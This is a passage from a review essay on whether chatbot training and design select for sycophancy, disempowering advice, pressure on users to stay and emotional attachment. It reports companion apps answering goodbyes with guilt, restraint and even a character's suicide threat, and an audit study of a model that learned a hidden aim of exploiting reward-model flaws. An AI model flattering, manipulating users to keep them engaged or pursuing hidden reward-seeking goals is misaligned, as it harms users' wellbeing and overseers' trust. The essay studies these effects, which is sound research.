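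However, an average can hide selection in opposite directions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-N raises the rate of a behaviour on a given prompt if the behaviour is overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. That condition could hold for only some kinds of prompt. If the reward model raised the rate from 50% to 70% when parents asked what to do, and lowered it from 50% to 30% when users described conspiracy theories, the average over equal numbers of both would stay at 50%.

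The paper does include cases in which the standard model preferred the disempowering reply. In one, an overwhelmed user who had a report due and had not eaten asked Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies told the user to eat and then go back to the report, but the one that gave firm orders scored 0.838 and the one that handed the decision back scored −0.139. The advice was nearly the same, so the comparison comes close to an editing test, but the replies differed in other ways too, and the first did what the user had asked. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the preference, so they don't show how common it is.

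The grader was also unreliable. It sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference between them, or to replies with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". The researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. Random errors could also have hidden a real preference. If the grader mislabelled a fifth of all replies at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. The artificial models don't help detect this problem, because they chose replies using the same grades that the researchers then used to score them.

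Other parts of training could still select for disempowerment. As the Claude 2 results show, reinforcement learning can increase a behaviour that best-of-N reduces. Earlier training may matter too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, from those that had only learned to predict text to finished chatbots. The untuned models seldom gave up an answer when a user objected, but every tuned version sometimes did. Tuning includes learning to imitate example replies as well as training on preferences, so testing only the reward model could miss part of the cause.

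The test also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether choosing between versions by their return rates would select for disempowerment.

### What other reward models favour

Other tests have found clearer preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues report that reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above a correction, and that training on those scores changed the chatbot's behaviour. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy in all five, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. These results concern agreement on matters of fact, so they don't contradict the flat result for disempowerment, which also covers making decisions for people.

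Written principles don't necessarily remove the preference. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma judge replies according to the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. That document discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's judgements gave sycophancy a positive weight. The reward model scores replies on separate named qualities, so the researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty. Models trained with the penalty responded less to users' stated opinions.

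A preference for disempowering replies might also be a by-product of a preference for confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models scored otherwise identical replies higher when they ended with a higher stated confidence. This editing test shows that confidence itself raised the score. Firm orders sound more confident than a suggestion followed by "you know your situation better than I do". With the unfinished report, the reward model may have been responding to that difference in tone.

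One could test this by writing four replies with the same advice. Two would make the decision for the user and two would leave it to her, with one confident and one hesitant reply in each pair. If only confidence changed the reward model's score, disempowerment would be a by-product. Developers would then have to choose a remedy carefully because, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting one bias can push training towards another. A chatbot penalised for giving orders might learn to express the same certainty in another way.

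### Audits for hidden objectives

All of these tests look for a preference that the researchers already suspect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied whether investigators could find a preference without knowing what to look for. They taught a language model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others on the list, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

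Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

The behaviours that training never rewarded are hard to classify. If chocolate was among the flaws left out of training, then training didn't select for chocolate itself, but it did select for the general aim that produced it. A chatbot that had learned to seek approval in this way might flatter users in situations where no reward model had ever scored flattery, and a best-of-N test of the reward model would not reveal it. Outside researchers would probably find it hard to detect too, because when they study commercial chatbots they usually have only the kind of access the fourth team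 had.

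## Companion apps that answer goodbye with pressure to stay

Researchers can measure how a chatbot behaves at a chosen moment even if they can only exchange messages with it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps such as Chai reply when a user says goodbye. Many of the replies pressed the user to stay, and in experiments such replies kept people talking. The researchers leave open how the apps came to reply this way.

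Between 11% and 20% of users said goodbye to these apps before leaving, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas told the Gazette that a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave, and that a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

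### Six apps and 1,200 farewells

The researchers tested five popular companion apps and Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so nothing carried over from earlier conversations. Two people sorted the 200 final replies from each app and nearly always agreed.

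| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish; including it lowers the average to about 31%. In the 1,200 "real farewells" mentioned in their abstract, only the apps' side of each conversation was real. Long-standing users may face more or less pressure. Still, the audit shows that an app can press someone to stay after only four exchanges, before any relationship has formed.

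De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's zero as a sign that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. That is plausible, but a wellness app probably also differs from the others in its model, instructions and characters, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the result.

### What people did next

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had built to talk like a companion app. Each person then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five pressuring replies taken from the audit. They could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, then rated how much they would want to stop using such an app. The table combines results from the audit and both experiments.

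| Reply to the goodbye | Share of pressuring replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
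| Claim to be hurt | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic. Another 3.2% of the pressuring replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments didn't test.

All five replies clearly increased the number of messages and the time spent. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). That figure is large partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell. In absolute terms, the hint added between three and four messages and a little over 80 seconds.

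Participants rated how they had felt when they read the reply, and the researchers estimated how much of the extra use each feeling explained. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people complaining briefly before they left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment seemed to explain any of the effects. These estimates are weaker evidence than the effects themselves, because participants rated their feelings after they had finished chatting, and those who had stayed might have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

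Another experiment with 1,160 people supports the role of curiosity. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% included a polite reply, such as "You take care of yourself too". Much of the extra use therefore came from people who were still trying to leave. This fits the definition of compulsive use in a limited sense, but replying politely for a minute is very different from having a habit that causes harm.

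The neutral farewell closes the conversation, while almost any unfinished remark invites an answer, so a fairer control for the hint would be a harmless question, such as whether the user wants to save the chat before she goes. If that question kept people nearly as long, ordinary politeness would explain much of the effect.

Claims of hurt and physical restraint made people want to quit the app much more, while the hint, which kept them longest, had no significant effect on their wish to quit. De Freitas said in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic, though participants in the experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. *The Prompt*, a later summary of the research by the HBS AI Institute, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they suspect manipulation. So a company that tested replies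 on retention might drop the first two kinds of reply and keep the hint. But these participants were judging a fictional app from a single exchange, and what they said they would do may not match what real users do.

### Four possible origins

The experiments show that there is an incentive to pressure users to stay. If a company scored each reply by the number of messages that followed it, the hint would score 3.60 and the neutral farewell 0.23. But this doesn't show that the incentive influenced any company's training. The pressure might come from training on engagement, an instruction in the app's system prompt, imitation of human writing, or the character the user chose.

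Training on engagement should make pressure more common from one version of a model to the next, and the most effective forms should increase fastest. It should also change replies unrelated to goodbyes, such as those in which the chatbot ascribes grand significance to something. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* links such replies to longer conversations. A company could test whether training on engagement explains the pressure by sending the same conversations to successive versions of its model, with the prompt and characters unchanged.

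Two results from the audit are weak evidence against engagement training as the main cause. Chai, which had selected replies for conversation length, had the lowest rate of the five companion apps, and the two most common tactics across the apps produced the fewest extra messages in the experiment. But hints may have been very rare before any training, so they could have multiplied and still be uncommon. Settling this would require the rates before training, and the audit covered only one point in time.

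If a system prompt is responsible, the pressure should largely disappear when the same model runs without the prompt. The company can run this comparison in an afternoon, but outsiders usually can't see the prompt or remove it. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas similarly separates the raw capability of a chatbot from the app around it, which "might have other incentives". An instruction to keep the conversation going might be enough to cause the pressure, even if the prompt never mentions goodbyes. Finding that instruction wouldn't show whether the company had kept it because it made sessions longer.

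A chatbot could plead with users to stay because it imitates its training text, even without any incentive to keep them. Characters in fiction often plead with a departing lover, and the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm follows a convention of online role-play, where writers put actions between asterisks. If imitation is the source, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should already produce such pleas when researchers give it the same conversation to continue as a script.

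A difference between the base model and the finished chatbot would still need careful interpretation, because ordinary tuning may also make a model reluctant to let a conversation end. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that chatbots such as GPT-4o-mini seldom ended conversations when they played the user, though when they did, it was usually where a real person would have. Because the models were speaking as the user, this is only a hint about how they treat a user who wants to leave.

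The character a companion app plays can matter as much as the model behind it. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chat logs. One woman using Character.AI chose a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book she didn't know. The character became possessive and threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him. A model playing that part faithfully might produce the threat without any training on engagement.

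Other participants faced pressure without such a character. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app said that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". ChatGPT, in the role of one man's partner, would send him off to school and ask to hear that night how his day had gone. Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to hold on to users. Their interviews are convincing evidence of what it is like to receive such messages, but they can't show how the messages arose. Because the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted online about their relationships, the study also can't show how common the experience is.

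The audit didn't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the app. It used popular characters picked at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, but a new profile on Replika. Researchers could test the character's effect by sending the same goodbye to a jealous character and an easy-going one in the same app. An app's ranking can also select for possessiveness without any change to the model, if it promotes the characters that receive the most messages and possessive ones receive more.

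### Measuring each contribution

Several of these origins may operate together. Suppose researchers with full access to an app measured how often its model protests at a goodbye, adding one ingredient at a time:

| Set-up (invented figures) | Goodbyes met with pressure |
|---|---|
| Base model, easy-going character | 5% |
| Base model, jealous character | 20% |
| Tuned model, jealous character, no app prompt | 35% |
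| Tuned model, jealous character, app prompt | 57% |

Here the character adds 15 percentage points, tuning adds 15 and the prompt adds 22. Adding them in another order might give different figures, because a prompt that changes a tuned model's replies could have no effect on a base model's. The 15 points from tuning also wouldn't show that training had selected for getting users to stay. To show that, the company would have to repeat the tuning with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the user continues, much as Chai compared different labels.

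An app designed or trained to keep its most valuable customers may press them harder than others to stay. Researchers outside the company could test for this by holding identical conversations through accounts that differ only in their value to the company, such as one whose subscription is about to expire and one with months left. Imitation and choice of character don't predict any difference between the accounts, so a difference would suggest that information about the customer was reaching the model or the code around it. Finding no difference would prove little, because a company can select for pressure on everyone.

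In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated users with different personalities talked to Replika through paid accounts. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%. The researchers interpret the curiosity as a strategy to sustain engagement, but good listeners also ask questions. Researchers could adapt this method by repeating the conversations through free accounts, which would show whether Replika expresses as much curiosity to users who don't pay.

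### A message that needs no training experiment

When users try to delete their Character.AI account, a pop-up warns that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together". *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a UBC News article about research on people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots, describes the pop-up. Because it appears automatically as part of the interface, we can tell without comparing models that somebody decided users should see it before they leave.

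Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher, says some companies deliberately design their products to keep people online regardless of their health or safety. The wording of Character.AI's account-deletion message partly supports him. The company has a good reason to warn people that deletion is permanent, but it could do so without mentioning love. We can't tell from the message alone whether Character.AI kept it because it reduced account deletions, and the article includes no reply from the company. Records of any A/B test would help settle this.

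A notification can be partly selected for and partly a side effect. Another Character.AI user told Chen and Hiniker that while she was visiting her boyfriend's city, her companion sent messages to her phone asking why she wasn't with the companion instead. The company must have decided to let characters send notifications, but the jealousy could have come from the model, the prompt or the character.

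### Comparing models with benchmarks

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives many models the same prompts and scores their replies. One of its six categories, "user retention", covers replies that foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke such replies, used language models to produce more prompts, and had three models judge the results. Among 14 models, the rate of such replies ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The category doesn't involve goodbyes, and because the prompts were adversarial, these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users see replies that foster a sense of friendship.

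Models from the same company had similar rates when averaged over all six categories. Kran and colleagues suggest this could be because the models share data and training methods, or because the rates reflect each company's values and policies. We can't tell from the benchmark which explanation is right. The rates were less similar for user retention, where four Claude models, all made by Anthropic, ranged from 41% to 84%.

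Huang, Zhu and colleagues (*EUDAIMONIA*, 2026) used more natural prompts. They took opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, rewrote others to make problems easier to observe, and checked replies for nine kinds of behaviour. One is "engagement hooks", any tactic that extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others include flattery and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company. The overall violation rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, from the highest of the 26 models to the lowest. The rate was 19.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

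The newest models came out after Huang and colleagues had published the opening messages, so their makers could have trained on those messages. But Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also did best on 229 longer conversations that the researchers had kept private, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. It also shows that the makers of general chatbots can reduce such behaviour quickly, though we can't tell from the overall rates how much of the fall involved engagement hooks.

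Neither ranking shows why the models differ. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 series, the violation rate was 65.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 54.9% for one with 32 billion. Alibaba presumably had the same commercial interest in both, so a ten-point gap can arise without a difference in motive. The fall in Grok's rate could also have many causes, since successive versions differ in data, size and training. xAI may have trained against these behaviours or stopped rewarding something that had encouraged them.

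These benchmarks also test models without the prompts and characters of a companion app. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the private system prompts of commercial products, and Huang and colleagues filtered out requests for extensive role-play, so a good score may not carry over to a companion. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a man who had used Grok as a girlfriend. When he told it that he felt better, which might have ended the conversation, it asked him to say more. He may have been using an older version, or the role may have brought out behaviour that the benchmark's prompts don't.

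*CompanionSafe* (2026) comes closer to the situation that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because it tests companions over several turns and checks whether they let users leave. In one of its dialogues, the judge rated Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as safe because it respected the user's wish to leave. Researchers could use such a test to study causes as well as rank models. They could run it on an openly available model before and after tuning, and then with and without a companion prompt.

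## Randomised trials of prolonged chatbot use

De Freitas and colleagues could tell within ten minutes whether a chatbot's plea kept someone talking. Loneliness and dependence take longer to develop, so other researchers have run trials in which people talk to a chatbot nearly every day for several weeks. The researchers randomly assign each person to one version of the chatbot, so the groups are alike on average at the start. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

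A trial like this covers one step in the history of an effect:

training or launch decision → chatbot's behaviour → effect on the user → score

A randomised trial can test how a chatbot's behaviour affects its users. If people slept less when researchers gave them a chatbot that asks questions at midnight, this would show that the questions reduce sleep. It would not show why any company's chatbot asks such questions, because the researchers added them for the trial. Nor would it show whether tired users raise any score used to select chatbots.

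A company can't have selected a behaviour for an effect that the behaviour doesn't have. A trial that finds no effect can therefore rule out selection for that effect, provided the trial is large and long enough to detect the effect if it exists.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and collected more than 300,000 messages. Each person used one of three modes:

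- ordinary text
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an engaging voice, more expressive in both tone and content

Each person also had one of three kinds of conversation. Some could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). Combined with the three modes, this made nine groups.

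The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Their emotional dependence scale covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is close to dependence as defined here. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

The reported results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from March 2025, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, after adjusting for how long each person talked. These advantages were smaller among people who talked for longer. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier and less dependent than people assigned open conversation. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes. Anyone who cites the trial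 as evidence that voice protects people from loneliness is relying on the first version.

Adjusting for how long people talked was risky because the mode affected it. In the first version, people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. In an invented example of what can go wrong, half of the people are keen on chatbots and also lonelier than the rest, and neither text nor voice changes anyone's loneliness.

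| | Keen people | Casual people |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) with either chatbot | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes a day with text | 6 | 3 |
| Minutes a day with voice | 9 | 6 |

Among people who talk for six minutes a day, all the text users are keen and all the voice users are casual, so voice seems to lower loneliness by half a point. Comparing everyone assigned to text with everyone assigned to voice correctly gives 2.25 for both. This kind of problem could have produced the original advantage for voice.

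A company that chose among these modes by time spent would have kept the engaging voice, which people used for about 40% longer than text, though some of the extra time may only reflect that speaking is slower than reading. The revised result gives no sign that this choice would have increased dependence. But people averaged only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the starting scores would have partly hidden any effect that appeared in the first few days.

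The trial can't measure a deployment effect, because everyone in it had a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Why heavier users fared worse

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, and this was one result that held up after the revision. In the first version, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less time with other people, more problematic use and, most strongly, more emotional dependence. The heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day and the lightest about one minute.

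Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how long people talked, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have wanted longer conversations. They adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, which helps, but one questionnaire can miss someone's usual level. Suppose two people both score 2.5, but one is usually at 2.8 and was having a good day, while the other is usually at 2.2 and was having a bad one. A month later, both are back at their usual levels. If the lonelier person also talked more, talking will seem to have made her lonelier, even after the adjustment. The adjustment also can't account for changes during the month, such as a job loss that may make someone lonelier and give her more time to chat.

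The direction of the link between loneliness and use matters for selection, as it did with lost sleep. If loneliness has no influence on use, it is at most a by-product of longer conversations. If lonely people talk more, a company that chose which versions to keep by how many messages users sent could select for loneliness without measuring it. Two further experiments would separate these possibilities. In one, researchers would cap some people's use at five minutes a day, encourage others to talk for thirty, and compare their loneliness. In the other, they would try to change loneliness, perhaps by inviting half of the users to a weekly social group, and see whether those people then used the chatbot less.

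There is a little evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot use then deepens the loneliness. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that followed people over several months. The researchers concluded that both effects may occur, but urged caution because the analysis was exploratory. People felt less connected four months after a breakup, but a breakup didn't go with more chatbot use, which complicates the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots.

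### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. No person read the conversations.

The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Emotional cues were generally more common in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Most people sampled used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways.

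A survey answered by 4,076 people, 1,743 of them power users, found much smaller differences. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality, but few people in either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode had first been available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the people who talked to ChatGPT most.

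In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. These users had chosen to speak, and people may choose to speak when they want company, so the difference may not be an effect of voice. The trial assigned the mode at random, and the revised analysis found that it had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

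Emotional use is concentrated in a few people, so a trial's averages can miss its effects. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training can produce a model that finds and exploits a group as small as 2% of users. A trial with 981 people would include about 20 such users, spread over nine groups, and harm to them would barely change the averages. Heavy users also count for more in some scores. If a company trains on every message, a person who sends 200 a day contributes a hundred times as much data as one who sends two.

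### Setting how strongly a model seeks a relationship

The engaging voice differed from the neutral one in tone, wording and manner at once, and it came in only one strength. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made one kind of behaviour adjustable so that they could give people different doses of it.

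A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or experiences, or showing a personal interest in the user, and the other was impersonal. An algorithm then adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

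They applied the vector to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher doses seemed more relationship-seeking and that the replies stayed coherent. Steering was also harder to undo than a written instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

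The main trial ran for four weeks with 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares people who had the two positive doses with people who had the two negative ones. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except in the last two rows.

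| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
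| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, the differences in attachment come from the chatbot's behaviour. Loneliness, habit and constant availability were about the same in every group. This result is clearer than that of the MIT and OpenAI trial, perhaps because Kirk and colleagues compared more extreme versions and had about 400 people at each dose. They also asked about sadness, which is milder than the emotional dependence that Fang and colleagues measured.

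It is still uncertain which part of the behaviour people became attached to. The vector changes jokes, claimed feelings, personal interest and flattery together. As the dose increased from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, much as warmth training increased agreement with false beliefs. People may therefore have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them.

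### Liking fell while attachment grew

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and gradually came to like the impersonal ones more.

Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average and slightly faster at higher doses. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect their feelings about losing access more than a steadily growing bond. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which some theories of addiction treat as an early sign of dependence.

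The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once, and 44% said goodbye even though it took time and earned no extra pay. The rate was highest at moderately positive doses of relationship-seeking, but it was also raised at the most impersonal dose, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. However, participants in the month-long study were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those in the single-session study, which suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

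For 23% of participants, liking for the chatbot fell over the month while sadness at parting from it rose. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that about 4 more people in a hundred show the pattern when given a relationship-seeking version instead of an impersonal one, or about 9 more if the conversations are also personal. The classification counts any change in these directions, however small, and its only measure of wanting the chatbot is one question about sadness at parting. The 23% is therefore not the share of people who had trouble functioning without the chatbot.

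Well-being hardly changed over the four weeks. The margin of error for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which makes a large average benefit or harm unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this benefit also faded. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy conversations had helped and the personal ones had had no effect, so people who discussed personal matters may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

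A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control condition. It also found no significant effect on social health or relationships over 21 days. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, but this comparison wasn't randomised, and people who wanted more connection were also more likely to see the chatbot as more human. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so this trial rules out much less than the larger one.

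### What a dose curve shows about selection

Kirk and colleagues chose the doses themselves, so their trial involved no selection, but it can still show what selection would do. If a company trains on how much people like a reply and nobody measures attachment, whether attachment grows depends on how liking and attachment each vary with the dose.

| Dose | Short-term appeal | Attachment, if it rises with appeal | Attachment, if it doesn't |
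|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 55 | 36 | 46 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 44 | 38 |
| 1 | 61 | 41 | 40 |

Training on appeal moves the chatbot from 0 to 0.5 in both cases. This raises attachment by 4 points in the third column and lowers it by 5 in the fourth. The company used the same score both times, and any attachment that results is a by-product.

The curves in the real trial resemble the third column. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot too much. A company that rewarded only immediate appeal would therefore end up near the dose that causes the most attachment. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact peaks are uncertain and may differ slightly.

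Appeal and attachment diverged over time, but training selects between possible replies or versions, so the relevant comparison is which version scores higher when the company measures appeal. The relationship-seeking versions still scored higher on appeal after twenty sessions. Measuring appeal in the fourth week would therefore weaken the incentive to select them by more than half, but not remove it. Their lead was shrinking by about 0.36 points a session and at that rate would disappear after about twelve more sessions. But people may not keep losing interest that quickly, and few companies wait six weeks to collect a rating.

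A score based on return visits could select for attachment itself. People who were sadder at parting were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. But this was only what they said, and the researchers had paid everyone to attend, so we don't know who would have come back unpaid. Because the appeal faded over time, a longer trial might reach a point where people liked two versions equally but were still more attached to one. The researchers could then stop paying and see which version people returned to. If people returned more often to the version they were more attached to, liking would be unlikely to explain the difference.

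Kirk and colleagues think that training on short-term preferences may explain why current chatbots are so sociable. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from the ordinary Llama to the peak. The trend fits their explanation, but it would also appear if companies had decided to give their chatbots more personality. Scoring the same models before and after preference training would help distinguish the two explanations.

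### Companion users outside a trial

A minority of participants in the two larger trials already used AI for company. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 8% of participants had been using AI weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4% daily. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such users more closely in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories.

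Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, a partner or something similar. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and those who named it reported lower well-being. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the app intensively or disclosed more about themselves.

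Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests in its headline that the companions cause harm. The survey it reports can't show this, because it measured use and well-being at the same time and didn't assign people to use or avoid chatbots. Its measure of well-being also includes loneliness and social support, so lonely people who seek out a companion would score low even if the chatbot had no effect on them. People with few close contacts had lower well-being, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship made that link stronger or weaker.

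Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found for time spent with ChatGPT. The two studies measured use differently, and the survey's measure includes how involved people feel as well as how often they chat. Still, we would not expect opposite results if heavy use harmed everyone in the same way. Who the heavy users are and what they want from the chatbot probably explain much of both results.

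Loneliness doesn't fully explain who seeks companionship from a chatbot. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name companionship as their main use. Age, gender, relationship status, number of close contacts and time on the app together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named it.

People who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the app may lead people to use it more over time. The same pattern would appear if nobody's use changed and the less interested people quit in the first few weeks. Following new users from their first day, and counting those who quit, would show which explanation is correct.

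## Compulsive use and lost sleep

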